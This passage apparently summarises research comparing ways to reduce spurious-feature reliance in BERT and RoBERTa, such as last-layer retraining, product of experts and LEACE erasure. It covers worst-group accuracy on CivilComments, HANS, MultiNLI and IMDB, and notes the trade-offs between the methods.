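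| Method | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| SCER | 67.06% | 67.57% |
| Product of experts | 65.96% | 64.88% |
| Erasure (LEACE) | 65.41% | 64.55% |

The methods ranked differently on sentence pairs. On HANS, a weighted version of the product of experts did best, raising BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points to 64.99%. Retraining the last layer produced no such gain on HANS and lowered BERT's score on ordinary MultiNLI pairs by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a new output layer can't repair how the model handles grammar when the relevant patterns are spread across three labels. A developer therefore can't choose a method for one task by its results on another.

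Their results also give a reason not to treat an improvement as proof that the suspected words were spurious. Using product of experts to discount the ten single words most strongly linked to a label gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 69.34% on CivilComments, higher than the 65.96% from discounting UNMASK's patterns. All ten words were insults, which are mostly genuine evidence of toxicity.

One reason may be that worst-group accuracy depends on the balance between flagging harmless comments and missing toxic ones. When product of experts used UNMASK's patterns instead of single words, the model was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic comments for each of the eight demographic identities. Khani and Liang observed the same trade-off for "gay". Whether the patterns or the single words look better therefore depends on whether the worst group consists of harmless or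 toxic comments.

Discounting genuine words doesn't always lower accuracy much. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on IMDB reviews balanced by opinion words such as "superb", accuracy on reviews from the same collection fell only slightly, from 92.07% to 91.85%, probably because long reviews contain plenty of other praise.
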